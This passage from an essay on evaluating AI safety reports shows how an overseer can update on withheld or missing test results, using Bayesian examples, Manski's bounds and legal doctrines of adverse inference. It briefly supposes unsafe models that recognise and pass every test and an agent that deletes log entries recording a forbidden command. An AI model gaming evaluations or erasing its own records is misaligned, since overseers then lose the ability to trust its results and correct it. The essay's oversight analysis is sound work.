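2. Mark each test as reported, withheld with an explanation, or missing.
3. Estimate the selection rule: how likely the developer was to run each test and to publish each possible result.
4. Calculate how much more probable the whole record is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe.
5. Change the doubtful assumptions one at a time.
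6. Ask the developer for whatever would move the answer most.

### Listing what should be there

The list comes first because people who start with the report tend to judge only what is in it, as Enke's participants did. An overseer can compile it from the developer's safety framework, its system card for the previous model, competitors' cards and published reporting standards. Stanford HAI suggests asking exactly what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Page and colleagues recommend that at least two people do the assessment independently and then settle their differences.

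A gap in the reported results is more suspicious when the researchers probably have the missing result. Page and colleagues would suspect a trial that reports deaths from one cause but not deaths overall, because anyone who counted the first must have counted the second. They would also suspect researchers who promised separate results for heart attacks and strokes but published only a favourable combined figure. An AI developer might similarly publish hacking scores for a model with its safeguards on but not off, or merge four promised risk scores into one. A gap is less suspicious if the study plan shows that nobody meant to measure the outcome, or if the equipment was faulty.

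If the developer explains why it withheld a result, the overseer should not update on the omission as long as the same reason would have applied to a good result. Otherwise, the overseer should treat the omission as if it were unexplained.

### Five promised tests

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to running five tests on every new model. It reports that its latest model passed three of them, and gives neither a result nor an explanation for the other two. Each test is as accurate as the toy test, which 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass. The developer ran no test more than once. Before reading the report, the overseer thought the model was 70% likely to be safe. These numbers are illustrative.

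An overseer who ignores the silences multiplies the starting odds of 7 to 3 by 4.5 for each pass, which gives odds of about 213 to 1, or a probability of 99.5%.

Taking the silences into account requires a selection rule. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the developer never ran a given test, and that it publishes every pass but only a quarter of failures. Each test then has three possible outcomes for the reader:

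| What the overseer sees | Probability if the model is safe | Probability if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 4.5 |
| A failure | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.16 | 1/8 |
| Silence | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.26 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.68 | 0.38 |

Three passes and two silences therefore give:

7/3 × 4.5³ × 0.38² ≈ 31

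Odds of 31 to 1 give a probability of about 97% that the model is safe, down from 99.5%. The chance that it is unsafe has risen from about 1 in 210 to 1 in 32.

If the developer instead ran all five tests and never publishes a failure, each silence is a hidden failure with a ratio of 1/8:

7/3 × 4.5³ × (1/8)² ≈ 3.3

The model is then only 77% likely to be safe, so the whole report has barely moved the overseer from 70%.

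### If the tests share a weakness

The calculation so far assumes that an unsafe model that passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. That could easily be wrong. Weak elicitation might affect all five tests, or the model might recognise them all as tests.

Return to the middle case, with its answer of 97%, and suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model passes every test it takes, for some such shared reason. An unsafe model can now produce the record in two ways:

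- An ordinary unsafe model does so with probability 0.16³ × 0.68² = 0.0019.
- A model that passes everything is silent only on tests the developer didn't run, so its probability is 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.0205.

Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives 0.0038. A safe model produces the record with probability 0.72³ × 0.26² = 0.0252. The ratio is about 6.7, which turns odds of 7 to 3 into about 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the model is safe. A fairly small suspicion nearly doubles the chance that the model is unsafe, from 3% to 6%.

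More passes would not remove this suspicion. If the developer ran the two missing tests and the model passed both, the estimate would fall from 94% to 93%, because five straight passes are what a model that passes everything would produce. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same effect in police line-ups. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased so that most witnesses pick the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

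A mixed record can therefore be more convincing than a perfect one. Four passes and one failure would raise the overseer's estimate to 99%, because in this example a model with the shared advantage passes every test, so a single failure rules it out. An overseer shouldn't rely on this, because real weaknesses are less likely to guarantee a pass every time. If models with the shared advantage still failed 5% of their tests by chance, the estimate would be 97%.

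### Which question should the overseer ask?

Starting from the 94% case, the overseer can change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the developer skipped a given test | 20% | 0% to 50% | 79% to 94% |
| Share of failures that it publishes | 25% | 0% to 50% | 94% throughout |
| Chance that an unsafe model passes everything | 10% | 30% to 0% | 89% to 97% |
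| Starting belief that the model is safe | 70% | 50% to 90% | 87% to 98% |

Over these ranges, the answer depends most on whether the developer ran the unreported tests. If it ran them all, each missing result must be a hidden failure, no matter how often the developer publishes other failures. The overseer should therefore first ask whether the developer ran the two tests. The estimate falls to 79% if it ran both and stays at 94% if it ran neither, in which case the overseer can ask it to run them now.

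An overseer who needs more than 94% before approving the model should also ask about the shared weakness. For example, the developer could secretly train a model to have a dangerous ability, give it to its testers, and see whether the tests caught it. If the overseer could rule out a shared weakness altogether, the existing record would support 97%, and passes on the two missing tests would raise that above 99.9%. Without such evidence, those two passes would not get the overseer above 94%.

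The ranking depends on the ranges. An overseer who thought an unsafe model might have a 50% chance of passing everything would get an answer as low as 84%, and might want to ask about elicitation first.

### When no selection rule is defensible

Sometimes the overseer has no basis for saying that a developer skips 20% of tests, or 5%, or half. The economist Charles Manski has developed methods for drawing conclusions from incomplete data without guessing why some of it is missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts by letting the missing results take every possible value. If a share m of the results is missing, and passes make up a share p of the full list, then:

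p ≤ true pass rate ≤ p + m

In the example, the model would pass between three and five of the five tests, or 60% to 100%. The width of this range equals the share of tests that are missing, so a larger set of tests with the same share missing would not narrow it.

A second source can narrow the range of possible rates. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and publishes 900 results, of which 850 are refusals. The true refusal rate on those requests is between 85% and 95%. An outside evaluator sends 1,000 requests of the same kind and can publish 800 results, including 680 refusals, so the true rate on its requests is between 68% and 88%. If the true rate is the same for both sets, it must be between 85% and 88%. Manski gives a similar example with the survival rates of three doctors' patients. The narrower range depends on the assumption that both sources measured the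 same thing, which would be false if the developer had updated the model between the two tests.

These limits describe test results, and turning them into limits on the chance that the model is safe takes more assumptions. Suppose the five tests have no shared weakness, the developer publishes every pass, and whether it runs a test or publishes a failure doesn't otherwise depend on how safe the model is. The ratio for a silence is then between 1/8 and 1, so the model is between 77% and 99.5% likely to be safe. If staff might have skipped tests because they doubted the model, a silence could be worse news than a failure, and the lower limit no longer holds. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

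The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case limits on surveys in the 1950s but gave them up because they were often very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing an unsafe one is worth −20, and holding the model back is worth 0. Releasing the model is then better if it is more than 67% likely to be safe, which is true throughout the range from 77% to 99.5%. If releasing an unsafe model were worth −10,000, the model would have to be 99.9% likely to be safe. That is above the whole range, so the overseer should hold the model back.

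If an unsafe release would cost 40, the threshold is 80%, which falls inside the range. Release is then worth between −1.6 and 9.8 on average. Manski describes two rules for such cases:

- Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. It would hold the model back, because 0 is better than −1.6.
- Minimax regret picks the option that could fall least far short of the best choice. It would release the model, because a wrong release loses 1.6 and wrongly holding back loses 9.8.

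Neither rule is correct in general, so the overseer has to say which it is using and why. For catastrophic risks, the two rules will often give the same answer because the possible loss from release is so large.

Manski also shows that when a decision-maker can divide people between two options, the minimax-regret choice is to do so. Here that would mean giving the model to about 86% of users. But the formula assumes that what one person receives doesn't affect anyone else. That is reasonable for a model that might give its users bad advice, but not for one that might help somebody make a pathogen, since a single user could harm everyone. A partial release doesn't reduce that danger in proportion to the number of users.

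### Missing evidence in court

When a party doesn't produce evidence it could have supplied, a court may draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion that the evidence would have hurt that party. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) describes a case in which Efobi claimed that Royal Mail had rejected his job applications because of his race. Royal Mail called two managers who knew how its recruitment generally worked, but none of the people who had turned him down. Efobi argued that the tribunal should hold their absence against the company. The UK Supreme Court thought tribunals should be free to use common sense in deciding whether to draw such inferences.

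AI developers can make the same substitution by answering a question about a missing result with a description of their usual testing process. The overseer should then keep marking the result as missing. Similarly, under US procedure, when one side asks a court to order disclosure, the court must treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer.

Courts are more cautious about spoliation, the destruction of evidence or failure to preserve it. Under the US federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a court may presume that the lost material was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it (EDRM, *Rule 37*). The drafters reasoned in the accompanying notes that material lost through negligence could have favoured either side. Before the rule took effect in 2015, several federal appeals courts had also allowed the inference when the loss was negligent.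 *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a legal article, notes that courts find the inference more reliable the more intentional the destruction was.

This agrees with Bayes' rule, because intent matters when it makes the loss depend on what the evidence showed. But an overseer doesn't have to prove intent before updating. Suppose an overseer thinks an AI agent is 70% likely to have behaved well, and then the developer can't produce the agent's logs. Logs disappear by accident 5% of the time, and a developer deliberately deletes damaging logs that survive 30% of the time. The logs would then be missing with probability 0.05 if the agent behaved well and 0.335 if it didn't, so the overseer's estimate should fall to 26%. If the developer can show that a routine system fault destroyed the logs, the estimate should stay at 70%. A court has reason to demand more proof because it is deciding whether to impose a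 severe penalty, while the overseer may only be deciding what to investigate.

Developers still have most of the results they leave out of system cards, so those omissions aren't spoliation. The federal rule's intent requirement applies only to lost material, and judges can instruct a jury about evidence that a party has but doesn't present. An ordinary adverse inference is therefore the closer parallel for an unpublished test, if the developer had the result, had a duty to publish it or had promised to, and has given no credible reason for withholding it.

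An accusation that a party hid or destroyed evidence is itself selected evidence, because an opponent in a lawsuit has an obvious motive to make one. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright accused it in July of hiding and destroying evidence. The newspapers argued that an employee's sworn testimony contradicted what OpenAI had told them earlier. In September, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (Claims Journal, 2026) covered a similar accusation in another dispute. Neither accusation concerns safety testing. An overseer should give them little weight unless a court upholds them, and could learn more from the employee's testimony than from the newspapers' accusation.

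An adverse inference is much harder to apply to a model, which may not know why it acted as it did. Deleting records is different because others can examine the action. If an agent erases only the log entries that record a forbidden command, the pattern suggests that their content mattered. If it clears every temporary file at the end of each task, the missing files are weak evidence of anything.

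### Admissions against interest

Courts generally allow a party's own damaging statements as evidence against it. One traditional reason is that people rarely say such things about themselves unless they are true. Another is that a party cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. This second reason supports admitting the statement but doesn't make it more credible.

The first reason applies well to a developer that reports a failed test. In the five-test example, a published failure has a ratio of 1/8 even though the developer publishes only a quarter of failures, because it publishes the same fraction whether the model is safe or unsafe. The overseer should therefore count reported failures in full and doesn't need to know how often the developer publishes them.

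An admission is less credible when it also benefits the developer. A warning that a model is extremely good at hacking also advertises the model to customers and investors, whereas an admission that the company's monitors missed an intrusion doesn't. So the overseer should ask what the developer stood to lose by each admission. Even a damaging admission supports only what it states, so a developer that admits to a minor incident hasn't shown that there was no major one.

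Admissions are usually believable because a person who confesses normally expects to suffer for it. That reason may not hold for models, because developers can train a model to confess by rewarding it. The model's admissions may still be accurate, but the evidence for that has to come from tests of how often it admits to things it didn't do.

### Are these numbers just invented?

The 20% chance that the developer skipped a test and the 10% chance of a shared weakness are guesses, not measurements. Someone could reasonably object that multiplying them produces another guess that only looks more precise. An overseer could also choose assumptions to reach the answer it wanted, which Manski lists among the ways that policy research arrives at false certainty. Experts may not be able to settle which assumptions to use either. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)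 calls human researchers' failure to agree on what to assume about missing data a severe difficulty.

But an overseer who refuses to guess is still making assumptions. Accepting the three passes at face value means giving each silence a ratio of 1 and ruling out any shared weakness. Those assumptions produce the 99.5%, and they are less plausible than the ones behind the 94%. If an overseer only calls the report "broadly reassuring", nobody can tell which assumptions it made or show that they were wrong. If it writes down "20% chance that the developer skipped the test", the developer can produce records showing that it ran every test or that its equipment failed, and a critic can point to the last three gaps.

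The overseer should publish both a range and a best estimate. It should fix the assumptions behind each before opening the report, so that it can't adjust them to suit the result. The range gives people who disagree about the developer's honesty something they can all accept. But publishing only the range would hide useful information, and *Instrumental Variables* (2014) criticizes some work in Manski's tradition for this. In the example, "77% to 99.5%" doesn't show that most of the range's width depends on whether the developer ran two particular tests.

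An overseer that writes down its assumptions can also check them later. The middle case implies that about half of the gaps are tests the developer never ran and the rest are hidden failures. Suppose that lawsuits, leaks and later system cards explain ten of a developer's gaps, and nine turn out to be failures. Even after allowing for failures being more likely to leak, the overseer was probably too generous. When it reads that developer's next report, it should assume a much lower chance that a gap is a skipped test.
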